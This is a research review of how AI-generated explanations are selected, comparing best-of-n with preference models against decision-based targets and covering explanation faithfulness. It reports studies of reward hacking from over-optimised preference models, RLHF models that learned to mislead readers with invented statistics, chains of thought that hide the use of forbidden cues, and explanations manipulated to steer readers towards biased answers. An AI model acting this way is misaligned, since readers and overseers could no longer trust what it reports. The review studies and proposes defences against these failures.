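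The mathematics behind this test comes from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), by Khalaf and colleagues. According to Gui and colleagues, it studies cases in which quality rises to a single peak, and proposes a method called HedgeTune and a variant of best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson. Gui and colleagues also describe Best-of-Tails (2026), which estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is and selects more cautiously when it is heavy. Best-of-Tails needs no judgements, which makes it attractive for explanations. But when Gui and colleagues tried to predict failures from the spread of the top scores alone, their predictions were worse than chance. They could not test Best-of-Tails itself on the same data.

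### Average quality or win rate

The earlier analysis, by Huang and colleagues, found that best-of-n is suboptimal for average quality, even with the best possible n. This is compatible with Sriraman and Block's proof that best-of-n is optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor, because average quality and win rate are different measures. Adam Block is an author of both papers.

Huang and colleagues compare best-of-n with an ideal generator that writes good responses more often. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of it by at most

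C/n + √(n · ε²),

where C grows with the difference between the two generators, and ε² is the preference model's mean squared error on ordinary samples. The first term shrinks as n grows, because good responses are more likely to be among the candidates. The second grows, because best-of-n can make a rare, badly over-scored response up to n times as likely as before. The two balance when n is about (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving the error raises the best n by about 59%. Even then, the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3) in the worst case, while the rule with weights proportional to the score gets it down to ε. For an error of 0.01, that is 0.046 against 0.01.

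Sriraman and Block measure win rate against a fresh sample, and the preference model's error as the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order. On these measures, the rule Huang and colleagues propose can do far worse than picking at random from the top-scoring fraction.

A selection rule can beat a random sample most of the time and still lower average quality. Suppose one rule wins by 0.2 points in 90% of cases and loses by 3 points in the other 10%. Another wins by 0.2 points in 80% of cases and loses by 0.2 in the rest. The first has the higher win rate, but it lowers average quality by 0.12 points, while the second raises it by 0.12. Average quality is the better measure for explanations of medical advice, where a bad mistake can do serious harm. If the worst explanations are merely clumsy, win rate is enough, and it is easier to measure with pairwise comparisons.

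Neither theorem is precise enough to choose n. In Sriraman and Block's bound, the possible loss of win rate is about n times the share of wrongly ordered pairs. If a preference model gets 25% of pairs wrong, the bound allows the maximum loss at only 4 candidates, although best-of-n often works well far beyond that. Huang and colleagues' main comparison doesn't settle the dispute either, because its answers were either right or wrong, which makes average quality and win rate equivalent.

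### A procedure for choosing n

Both sides agree that n needs tuning, and the tuning has to use fresh human judgements. The preference model's own scores always favour the largest n. A project could do it as follows:

1. Fix the generator, the prompt and the preference model, and set aside about 200 questions that played no part in training.
2. Draw 64 candidates for each question, or as many as the finished system could afford, and put them in random order.
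3. Record the highest-scoring candidate among the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Each doubling changes the winner half of the time, so each question yields about four different explanations.
4. Have three people rate each of these explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing its score or its n. Someone who knows the subject should also mark serious errors, because raters who share the preference model's blind spots won't notice the fall.
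5. On half of the questions, find the n with the highest average rating. Then take the smallest n whose rating is about as good and whose winners contain no more serious errors.
6. On the other half, compare that n with 1 and with 64. If the advantage disappears, the first half was probably misleading, and a smaller n is safer.

The 800 explanations need 2,400 ratings, which would cost about $615 at 26 cents each, plus the expert's time. The test can still miss rare faults. If an expert finds no serious errors among 100 winners, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 3%.

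When the results don't show a clear difference between two values of n, the smaller one is usually better. Under the normal model, 16 candidates give about three-quarters of the gain that 64 give, and they are much less likely to include one with a rare fault that the preference model rewards.

After launch, people should go on rating a small sample of the selected explanations. The clearest sign that n is too large is that the winners' scores rise with n while people's ratings stay level or fall. Other signs can appear before ratings change:

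- Serious errors are more common among the winners at a large n than among ordinary candidates.
- Winners get longer, more technical or more assertive as n grows, without adding relevant information.
- Several preference models agree about ordinary candidates but disagree about the winners.
- Many winners score higher than anything in the training data.

None of these signs proves that the explanations are worse, since a good explanation can also be long or score unusually high. But they are reasons to have people compare the explanations selected at the current n with those selected at a quarter of it. A change to the generator, the prompt or the preference model can move the peak, so a new test is needed after each change.

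## Explanations people prefer and explanations that help them decide

Tuning n with fresh human ratings guards against explanations that people dislike, but it doesn't test whether the explanations help people decide. Even a preference model that predicts preferences well can select explanations that do little to help readers decide. The most direct evidence comes from Shu and colleagues, who trained the same generator once on people's preferences and once on their decisions, then measured how often readers decided correctly.

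### One generator, two targets

Readers had to judge whether a person or an AI model had written a short Reddit post. The researchers collected 2,260 posts from before the release of ChatGPT, and GPT-5.4 wrote a matching post from a summary of each one. The explanations were short lists of things to look for, such as a type of phrasing with a quoted example, and never included an answer.

Over four months, 2,452 visitors to a public research website made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 of these texts, with explanations from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1. They were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers used these decisions to train a decision model that predicts, from a text and an explanation, the probability that a reader will answer "AI". They also collected 18,891 pairwise comparisons of explanations from 1,819 people and fitted a Bradley–Terry preference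 model to them. Both models used small networks on top of a frozen language model, and the two datasets were similar in size, so neither model had a large advantage in design or data.

Each model then supplied the reward for training a version of Qwen 3.6, a generator with 27 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The reward for one version was the preference score. The reward for the other was the logarithm of the predicted probability that a reader would answer correctly, so its training used the true author of each text.

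In 550 comparisons on new texts, people chose the preference-trained explanation over one from the three original models 62.2% of the time, so preference training worked as intended. In the main experiment, 1,277 people made 14,789 decisions about 678 new texts. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one source of explanations or to none. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct decisions, adjusted for differences between readers and between texts.

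| Source of the explanation | All texts | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50.2 | 55.0 | 45.4 |
| Untrained generator | 51.2 | 59.9 | 42.4 |
| Untrained generator, with helpful and misleading examples in the prompt | 53.1 | 63.3 | 42.6 |
| Trained on preferences | 54.0 | 62.9 | 44.9 |
| Trained to identify the author itself | 54.7 | 61.1 | 48.2 |
| Trained on a language model's simulated decisions | 55.2 | 61.9 | 48.3 |
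| Trained on human decisions | 63.8 | 66.7 | 60.8 |

Decision training beat preference training by 9.8 points. Most of the difference came from the AI-written texts, where it was 15.9 points. On human-written texts it was 3.8 points, which could be chance. Preference-trained explanations scored 3.8 points higher overall than no explanation, with a standard error of roughly 2, so it isn't certain that they helped.

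### Why the preferred explanations failed

One AI-written post posed as a student who was stuck on a project and stressed that nobody else should do the work. Both trained generators cited this disclaimer. The decision-trained one listed it under "carefully balanced disclaimers", which suggests that a machine wrote the post. The preference-trained one described it as a sign of "self-aware ethical boundaries common in genuine student queries", which sounds insightful but points readers to the wrong answer.

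GPT-5.4 classified the explanations by the kind of author they suggested. For AI-written texts, 81.4% of the decision-trained explanations suggested AI, compared with fewer than 40% of those from any other source. In the original data, readers of AI-written texts were right 65.3% of the time when the explanation suggested AI and 37.3% when it suggested a person.

The comparisons gave the preference model almost no information about whether an explanation pointed to the correct answer. When one explanation of an AI-written text suggested AI and the other suggested a person, raters preferred the correct one only 50.8% of the time. They more clearly preferred length, choosing the longer explanation 58.7% of the time when it had over 50 more words. When the difference was smaller, they chose the longer one between 49.7% and 52.7% of the time.

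The 50.8% suggests that the raters didn't know who had written the texts. If they had known, they could have rejected explanations that supported the wrong answer, and a preference model trained on their choices might have done much better. Shu and colleagues did not test this. Telling raters the correct answers would be an easy improvement for any project that has them for its training questions.

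Training a generator on the true answers is probably not enough, though. Two other generators in the table were also given the true authors during training, but people who read their explanations were right only about 55% of the time. One of these generators learned to identify authors with 85.6% accuracy, but its explanations didn't make readers similarly accurate. The decision-trained generator also had the advantage of a model of how people react to explanations.

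### How far the result extends

Shu and colleagues trained the generator and did not test best-of-n. Selection might have had enough good candidates to choose from. If each candidate independently had a 30% chance of pointing to the right answer, a set of eight would include at least one that did 94% of the time. Identifying a good candidate is harder. The decision model ranked the more helpful of two explanations of the same text higher 64.1% of the time, counting ties in reader accuracy as half, and 72.4% of the time when reader accuracy differed by at least 25 points.

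The participants were unpaid volunteers on a website about spotting fakes, and the researchers collected no demographic information. Only 97 of them saw preference-trained explanations, compared with 325 for decision-trained ones. The conditions didn't all run at the same time, so changes in the website's visitors could explain part of the difference. The 62.2% preference result came from comparisons with explanations from other models. People never chose between the preference-trained and decision-trained explanations, so we don't know which they would have liked more.

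In a second experiment, readers guessed a speaker's party from speeches in the US Congress. The researchers collected 11,615 new decisions to train the decision model. On 300 new speeches, readers were right 50.7% of the time without an explanation, 51.2% with explanations from a prompted generator and 61.7% with decision-trained ones. This is good evidence that decision training works on more than one task, but the experiment had no preference-trained condition.

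A better target can still be over-optimised. The decision model predicted that readers of the decision-trained explanations would be right 71.2% of the time, but their unadjusted accuracy was 63.7%, so more than a third of the predicted gain over no explanation did not appear. For the other three trained generators, the predictions were accurate or too low, so the model overestimated accuracy only for explanations trained to score well on it. Accuracy still rose, but one training run can't show whether stopping earlier would have raised it further. A project that selects with a decision model therefore has to tune n on fresh decisions, just as it would tune a preference model on fresh ratings.

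### When the system's answer is wrong

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people judge whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a given percentage. A simulated AI system gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions. It explained the advice either by listing the ingredients it had recognised or by showing four similar plates. Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 68% found them more helpful.

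When the advice was right, people answered correctly 81% of the time with ingredient lists and 78% with similar plates, a difference that could be chance. When the advice was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% with similar plates. If we take these figures at face value, the less popular similar plates lead to better decisions when the system is wrong more than one time in six, and the ingredient lists do when it is wrong less often.

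Preference training can make errors harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Experienced readers with access to the full passage had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

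| Preference model used in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on general chatbot comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |

Readers approved of more answers after training, by 9.4 and 6.0 points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and some included invented statistics that convinced readers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. Best-of-n selection would probably do less damage, because reinforcement learning can change a generator much more. But a preference model that gives high scores to consistent, well-supported arguments will also do so when the answer is wrong.

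The plausibility ratings from Palta and colleagues show that arguments can blur the difference between right and wrong answers. Without arguments, people rated the correct answers to the CommonsenseQA questions 1.94 points above the wrong ones on a five-point scale. The gap shrank to 1.05 when each answer came with an argument in its favour, and recovered only to 1.46 when an argument against each answer was added. These arguments came from the generator whose explanations annotators had most often chosen as the best and most believable. Longer arguments didn't change the ratings more than shorter ones, so the extra length that leads people to prefer an explanation may do little to persuade them.

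### Rating an explanation is not the same as using it

Buçinca and colleagues also ran a version in which 183 people had to predict the AI system's answer from its explanation. The preference reversed, and 62% said they would rather have the similar plates if they had to judge real food. The researchers suggest that predicting the system's answer forces people to study the explanation, while people making their own decision can skim it or just follow the advice. Paid raters who compare two explanations also have to study them, but most readers of the finished system will be making their own decisions.

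In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of data from the same people. Their 126 participants answered maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models. For each question, a participant first chose which of two plans looked more helpful, then received one of them at random. The researchers recorded 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan.

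Participants' preferences identified the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Six public preference models and GPT-4o did no better. Participants did about as well with plans they had rejected as with plans they had chosen, so differences in taste don't explain the low accuracy. They tended to prefer short plans and plans that repeated words from the question, but neither feature predicted success. Raters in the AI-text experiment preferred long explanations, so no single correction for length would suit both tasks.

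A plan is not quite an explanation, because it tells people what to do rather than why an answer is correct. But the result is some evidence that the other studies' findings are not limited to spotting AI text or judging food.

### Selecting when nobody knows the answer

Shu and colleagues could reward correct decisions because they knew who had written each training text. A best-of-n selector has to score candidate explanations for new questions, where the right answer is usually unknown, so it needs an estimate of that answer.

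Suppose the system gives "yes" a probability r of being right, and the decision model predicts that a reader of explanation e will answer "yes" with probability s(e). If the reader knows nothing relevant that the two models don't, the expected accuracy is

r · s(e) + (1 − r) · (1 − s(e)) = (1 − r) + (2r − 1) · s(e).

When r is above 0.5, this rises with s(e), so the selector always picks the explanation that moves readers most towards the system's answer. Whether that helps depends on how often the system is right. The table shows what happens if selection raises the share of readers who follow the system from 60% to 80%, both when the system is right and when it is wrong.

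| System's accuracy | Reader accuracy before | Reader accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 74% |
| 75% | 55% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 48% | 44% |

In an experiment reported in *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024), people traded shares in a simulation with help from an AI system that predicted prices. Each day the system could explain its prediction with any of 512 combinations of three heat maps and six sentences. A model of the user predicted how each combination would change the person's order, and the system showed the combination predicted to bring that order closest to the one it recommended.

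In a period when the price predictions were 75% accurate, traders generally earned more with the selected explanations than with all nine or with only those for the most likely prediction. In a period when the predictions were 33% accurate, which is chance for three options, selection didn't help, and showing all nine explanations worked better. The groups had only 39 and 35 people, so the size of these effects is very uncertain. Fukuchi and Yamada contrast their model, which predicts what people will do, with Wiegreffe and colleagues' acceptability filter.

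The estimate of the right answer can be better than the system's own. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) combined the AI system's answer with people's unaided judgements. The combined answer was generally more accurate than either alone. They then adjusted the explanations, which scored how much each word or fact had counted, to steer readers towards the combined answer. Decisions became significantly more accurate in three of four tasks: predicting income, predicting reoffending and detecting biased text. In the fourth, detecting toxic text, people were already right more than 80% of the time. Li and Yin built their models of readers' behaviour with data from only 42 to 80 people per task.

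The same technique works for harmful targets. When Li and Yin steered readers towards high income estimates for men and low ones for women, their decisions became less fair. Readers rated these explanations just as useful and transparent as unaltered ones, so a selector's bad target would not show up in user ratings. Someone has to audit the target, and separately check how readers decide when the target is wrong.

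### Collecting decision data

For the road-salt system, the training questions could come from past winter nights for which the council knows whether salting worked. A road manager sees the forecast, the system's advice and one explanation, and decides whether to send the lorries. The program assigns the explanation at random and sometimes shows none. Without random assignment, an explanation could look helpful just because better managers happened to read it.

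The advice should be wrong about as often as it will be in the finished system. If the advice is always right, the decision model will learn that the best explanation is the one that makes people follow it, and will have no examples of explanations that help people notice a mistake.

The before-and-after test that Joshi and colleagues used shows whether each person's answer changed. But for 53.9% of GPT-3's explanations on StrategyQA, people were right both times, so those cases couldn't show a benefit. Harder questions give more information about whether explanations help. Asking for a first answer may also change the second. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study in which people made the best decisions when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. A project should therefore ask for a first answer only if the finished system will also ask for one.

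Balepur and colleagues' design is useful when participants differ in ability. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which estimates the chance of a correct answer as

σ(γ · (θ − β)),

where σ is the logistic function, θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with a given plan, and γ is how strongly skill matters. If the same question has a lower β with one plan than with another, the first plan helps more. Balepur and colleagues also included the time people took, since a plan that leads to the right answer sooner is more helpful.

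Individual decisions are noisy, so detecting that one explanation raises accuracy on a question from 50% to 60% would take about 385 readers with it and 385 without it. Shu and colleagues had an average of 3.9 decisions for each text and explanation, so their decision model had to learn from features that many explanations share. Its average loss on new texts was 0.57, compared with 0.67 for a version without the explanation as input and 0.69 for always predicting 50%. This comparison is worth repeating in any project, because a model whose predictions don't depend on the explanation can't be used to choose between candidates.

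The evidence for replacing human readers with a language model is discouraging. With the original explanations of the Reddit posts, a language model playing the reader was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for people, but it could already recognise much of the AI writing without help. In Palta and colleagues' study, arguments for correct answers raised the models' plausibility ratings but lowered people's. Joshi and colleagues trained a generator using small language models as readers and got small improvements. The share of explanations that turned a wrong answer into a right one rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share after which people were wrong fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. Similarity to a reference explanation was an even worse guide, and had almost no relation to whether an explanation helped.

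The final test should compare the decisions new readers make when given the selected explanation, the greedy explanation or no explanation. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65% takes about 1,470 independent decisions per group, nearly twice the 780 comparisons needed to detect a 55% win rate. The test should also report results separately for cases where the system is wrong, since an improvement on the easy cases can hide them.

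### When preference is the right target

Many explanations don't lead to a decision. Someone who asks out of curiosity why salt melts ice wants an explanation that is true, clear and pitched at the right level. Once an expert has ruled out false candidates such as C, readers' preferences are a sensible way to choose among the rest. The same applies when a trusted source has already settled the answer and the reader only needs the reason, because a persuasive explanation is much less dangerous when its conclusion is known to be correct.

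Preference may also be the only practical target. It might take thirty years to learn whether an explanation led someone to a good pension choice, and questions of taste or values may have no correct decision to record. Raters can still help by answering narrower questions, such as whether an explanation mentions the main reason to doubt the advice.

Even where decisions matter, preferences can break ties between explanations. If the decision model predicts that A and B will lead road managers to equally good decisions, the system might as well show the one the managers prefer, since people may not read explanations they dislike. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using subjective measures alongside measures of performance.

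## Explanations that misreport how the model reached its answer

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what caused the model's answer. Human preferences between explanations do not show whether they are faithful, and neither do measurements of whether explanations help readers decide. Selecting explanations by preference can even favour those that conceal the cause.

### Why better raters don't help

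Suppose two versions of the road-salt system give the council the same advice and the same explanation, which cites the forecast. The forecast led to the advice in one version, while the word "schools" in the question led to it in the other. A chemist would find both explanations correct, but only the first is faithful. A preference model has to give them the same score because the question and the text are identical. More comparisons would give a more precise estimate of what people prefer, but no information about what caused the advice.

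In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) trained models to write explanations that depend on the same words of the question as the answer does. Three annotators then rated 80 explanations for plausibility. Explanations from the original models averaged 2.92 out of 3, and those from the trained models averaged 2.88. Such high scores left little room to show an improvement, but the researchers used the ratings only to check that the text still read well. They say that annotators can't directly assess whether an explanation and an answer depend on the same words.

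### Why an answer is true and why the model gave it

Faithfulness often doesn't matter. Explanation A is just as good for someone who is only curious about road salt, even if the model memorised the answer from a quiz. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' test of GPT-3, the prompt supplied the answer, so the model hadn't made a decision that its explanation could report.

Faithfulness matters when readers treat the explanation as evidence about the model. If a road manager reads that the system recommended salt because of the forecast, they will expect different advice on a warm night. But if the word "schools" led to the recommendation, the system may still recommend salt at 10 °C. In the United States, lenders who refuse a loan must state their main reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the law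 requires those reasons to be the real basis of the model's decision. Checking that each stated reason is true isn't enough, because a reason can be true and have played no part in the decision.

### Two tests with a forbidden cue

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tested what happens when a preference model selects responses to prompts that contain a useful cue and an instruction not to use it.

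In "Math Book", the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt also contains three problems and solutions to two of them, including the solution to the problem the model has to answer, with the instruction "Do not use the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." In "BiasQA", the model chooses a male or female pronoun for a sentence, for example one about a client who hears good reviews of a toolmaker's service. The profession could influence the model's choice, and the prompt includes an instruction not to rely on stereotypes about it.

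The generator, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) followed by an answer, so selection could change the answer as well as the explanation. An existing preference model with 27 billion parameters chose among up to 16 responses. A larger Llama model then checked whether each selected response disclosed the use of the cue. The table gives percentages of responses.

| Selection and prompt | Math Book: correct | Math Book: admitted | BiasQA: stereotyped | BiasQA: admitted |
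|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response, cue removed | 56.4 | 0.1 | 49.1 | 9.8 |
| One response, cue present | 75.2 | 2.7 | 56.7 | 23.3 |
| Best of 16, cue removed | 78.6 | 0.0 | 51.5 | 8.1 |
| Best of 16, cue present | 93.6 | 1.7 | 72.4 | 30.3 |

The rows without the cue use counterfactual prompts, which differ from the originals only in the cue. For Math Book, the researchers replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem. For BiasQA, they replaced the profession with a neutral word such as "person". If the answers change, the cue probably influenced them. With a single response per prompt, the solution raised accuracy by 18.8 points, but only 2.7% of responses mentioned using it. So at least 16% of responses were correct because of the solution but did not mention it.

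In a separate test on 200 problems, Ferreira and colleagues showed why selection might favour explanations that don't mention using the solutions. When the prompt forbade using the solutions, the preference model gave correct responses lower scores if they mentioned using them. Without that instruction, it scored correct responses highly whether or not they mentioned it.

The Math Book results are weaker evidence of growing concealment than they look. Selection raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% with the solution in the prompt and from 56.4% to 78.6% without it, so the gap between the two prompts shrank slightly. Much of the improvement probably came simply from choosing better answers. The fall in admissions from 2.7% to 1.7% is also small relative to the standard deviations between runs, which were 0.6 and 0.8 points.

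The BiasQA results are more worrying. Selection hardly changed the share of stereotyped answers when the profession was missing, but raised it by 15.7 points when the profession was included, while admissions rose by only 7 points. These totals don't show how many of the extra stereotyped answers came without an admission. With 16 candidates, including the profession raised admissions by 22.2 points, about as much as it raised stereotyped answers (20.9 points). The model used to detect admissions also matched the researchers' labels on only 79% of BiasQA responses, compared with 95% for Math Book, and it often flagged admissions that weren't there.

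A smaller generator gave clearer results on BiasQA. Selection raised its share of stereotyped answers from 55.8% to 68.1%, while its admissions fell from 27.6% to 26.5%.

### Adding the missing information

Ferreira and colleagues' remedy gives the preference model evidence about the cause:

1. The generator answers the original prompt.
2. It answers the counterfactual prompt, without the cue.
3. If the two answers differ, the program adds a sentence to the original response, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK."
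4. The preference model scores the response with that sentence included, and best-of-n selects the winner as usual.

Suppose the generator chooses option B when the prompt includes the solution and option D when it doesn't. The added sentence lowers the score of the response that chose B, so another response may score highest.

The researchers tried two rules for adding the sentence. One adds it whenever the answer changes. The stricter rule also requires that the original answer matches the cue and the new one does not, so the program needs access to the answer the cue favours. The table compares the rules on best-of-16. The gap is the difference between selecting with the cue in the prompt and selecting without it.

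| When the program adds the sentence | Math Book: correct | Gap closed | BiasQA: stereotyped | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.6% | | 72.4% | |
| After any change of answer | 92.3% | 9% | 65.7% | 32% |
| After a change away from the cued answer | 87.5% | 41% | 57.5% | 71% |

The figures for the stricter rule probably overstate how well it works. The rule penalises only correct answers in Math Book and only stereotyped ones in BiasQA, so it would reduce both even if it flagged responses partly by chance. If the generator can solve a problem without help in half of its runs, a correct response that ignored the solution has a 50% chance of being compared with a wrong one and receiving the sentence. Adding the sentence to every response had little effect, so the wording alone doesn't explain the result, but this doesn't rule out false alarms. Running each prompt several times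 and comparing how often each answer appears would reduce them.

The admission rate hardly changed under the stricter rule, going from 1.7% to 1.8% in Math Book and from 30.3% to 29.0% in BiasQA. The remedy seems to work by selecting responses that depend less on the cue rather than franker explanations.

The results were weaker when the researchers used the scores to train the generator with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They counted a response as unfaithful if it gave the cued answer without admitting it and the answer changed when they removed the cue. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful responses under greedy decoding, with the same preference model.

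| Generator | Math Book | BiasQA |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.8 | 13.7 |
| Trained on ordinary scores | 27.2 | 20.8 |
| Trained with the sentence after any change | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| Trained with the sentence after a change away from the cue | 23.6 | 12.3 |

The remedy halved the problem in BiasQA but made little difference in Math Book.

It also needs good counterfactual prompts, which are easy to write only when the developer already knows which cue to suspect. Removing "schools" from the council's question might change the right advice, because a council may have good reason to treat roads near schools first. If the question mentions both a school and a hospital, and either is enough to trigger the advice, removing only one will not change the advice. Ferreira and colleagues suggest having a language model find suspicious cues and rewrite the prompt without them, but they did not test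 this.

### When the answer is already fixed

A system that samples several explanations of one fixed answer can't use the remedy as it stands, because every candidate would get the same added sentence. The program could instead test whether the cue changed the answer and, if it did, have the preference model choose only among candidates that include this fact.

Selection works only if some of the candidate explanations mention the cue that influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) added hints to questions and sampled many responses in which the model had switched to the hinted answer. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for two others. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata or took the form of black squares marking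 an option, sampling more responses hardly raised the chance of a mention.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In such cases, other tests often found that the written reasoning did influence the answer, more than half the time for some models. This is a fair defence of the reasoning as a whole, but a reader who wants to know whether a profession affected the answer is still misled if the explanation leaves it out.

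It is difficult to detect whether a response acknowledges a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three detectors to the same 10,276 responses in which a hint had changed the answer. The detectors classified 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% of the responses as acknowledging the hint. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, the figure was 97.3% with one detector and 53.9% with another. The stricter detector, a Claude model, was meant to count a mention only if the response treated the hint as a reason for its answer. A model that selects explanations needs that stricter standard, since a response can mention the hint and then claim to have ignored it.

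### Selecting by a measure of faithfulness

Another option is to score each candidate's faithfulness directly. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, sampled 40 chains of thought for each question and picked the most and least faithful by one measure. They trained the generator on these pairs, then checked whether it also improved on other measures. The study is a chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

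The table describes the measures and gives the average time each took on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The last column shows that time multiplied by 16.

| Measure | What the test does | Time for one candidate | Time for 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts off a third of the reasoning and checks whether the answer becomes less likely | 0.04 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Filler tokens | Does the same after replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.04 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
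| Adding a mistake | Does the same after putting an error into the reasoning | 3.9 seconds | 1 minute |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning and checks that the answer stays the same | 5.4 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| CC-SHAP | Compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the reasoning | 5 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Unlearning | Trains the model to forget each step and checks whether the answer changes | 20 minutes | 5.3 hours |

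The first four methods measure whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. They can't detect causes that the reasoning omits, and they don't suit explanations written after the answer, because changing the explanation can't affect an answer the model has already given. CC-SHAP can handle those explanations, but it is too slow for most live systems. Unlearning tests only knowledge stated in the reasoning. According to the thesis, later work found that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text can also change the scores substantially.

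The measures agree only partly. Training on one of the first four improved another of them in 45 of 72 cases on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on another, compared with about 36 expected by chance in each set. Training on the added-mistake measure worsened the paraphrasing result in 8 of 12 cases. Training on the unlearning measure worked best, improving the other measures in 47 of 55 cases, but it also takes the most computation. All three generators were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

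Admoni and colleagues scored five explanations for each question by how closely the words that influenced the explanation matched those that influenced the answer. With one method of estimating influence, the average rank correlation was 0.18 for all five explanations and 0.32 for the best one. But when they used a second method, the two methods agreed on the best explanation for only about 20% of 10,880 questions, which is the rate expected from picking one of the five at random. Selecting an explanation by one score therefore gives little reason to expect it to be better by the other.

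Some disagreement is unavoidable because the measures test different claims. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for explanations that highlight words in the input. One common test keeps only the highlighted words and checks whether the model gives the same answer. Another deletes them and checks whether the answer becomes less likely. Suppose either "ice" or "frost" is enough to make the system recommend salt. Highlighting only "ice" passes the first test and fails the second. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that developers must justify their choice of measure by the explanation's purpose. Detection with such measures may also fail where it matters most, since *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that it fails where models are wrong.

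A more practical test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) gave a second language model the original question, the first model's reasoning and a changed version of the question. The reasoning passed if the second model correctly predicted the first model's answer to the changed question. The researchers kept only changed questions on which the two models disagreed, so that the second model couldn't predict correctly just by giving its own answer.

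For selection, this requires one extra answer from the generator for each changed question and one prediction for each candidate. About 75% of single responses typically passed, and at least one of eight passed for about 85% of questions, so even a perfect selector would gain only about 10 points. Training on this measure raised a score for detecting the influence of planted cues by 35 points, but improved predictions on more general changes by only 2 points. The gains also didn't carry over to cues against an answer, so passing the test for one kind of cue doesn't guarantee passing it for another.

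When a developer already knows which cue might influence the answer, the simplest course may be to give readers the results with and without that cue. The road-salt system could report that it recommended salt in 18 of 20 runs when the question mentioned schools and in 10 of 20 runs when it didn't. About 20 runs of each prompt give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 50%. The preference model can then choose the clearest explanation of the chemistry, and readers don't have to rely on that explanation to learn what influenced the advice.
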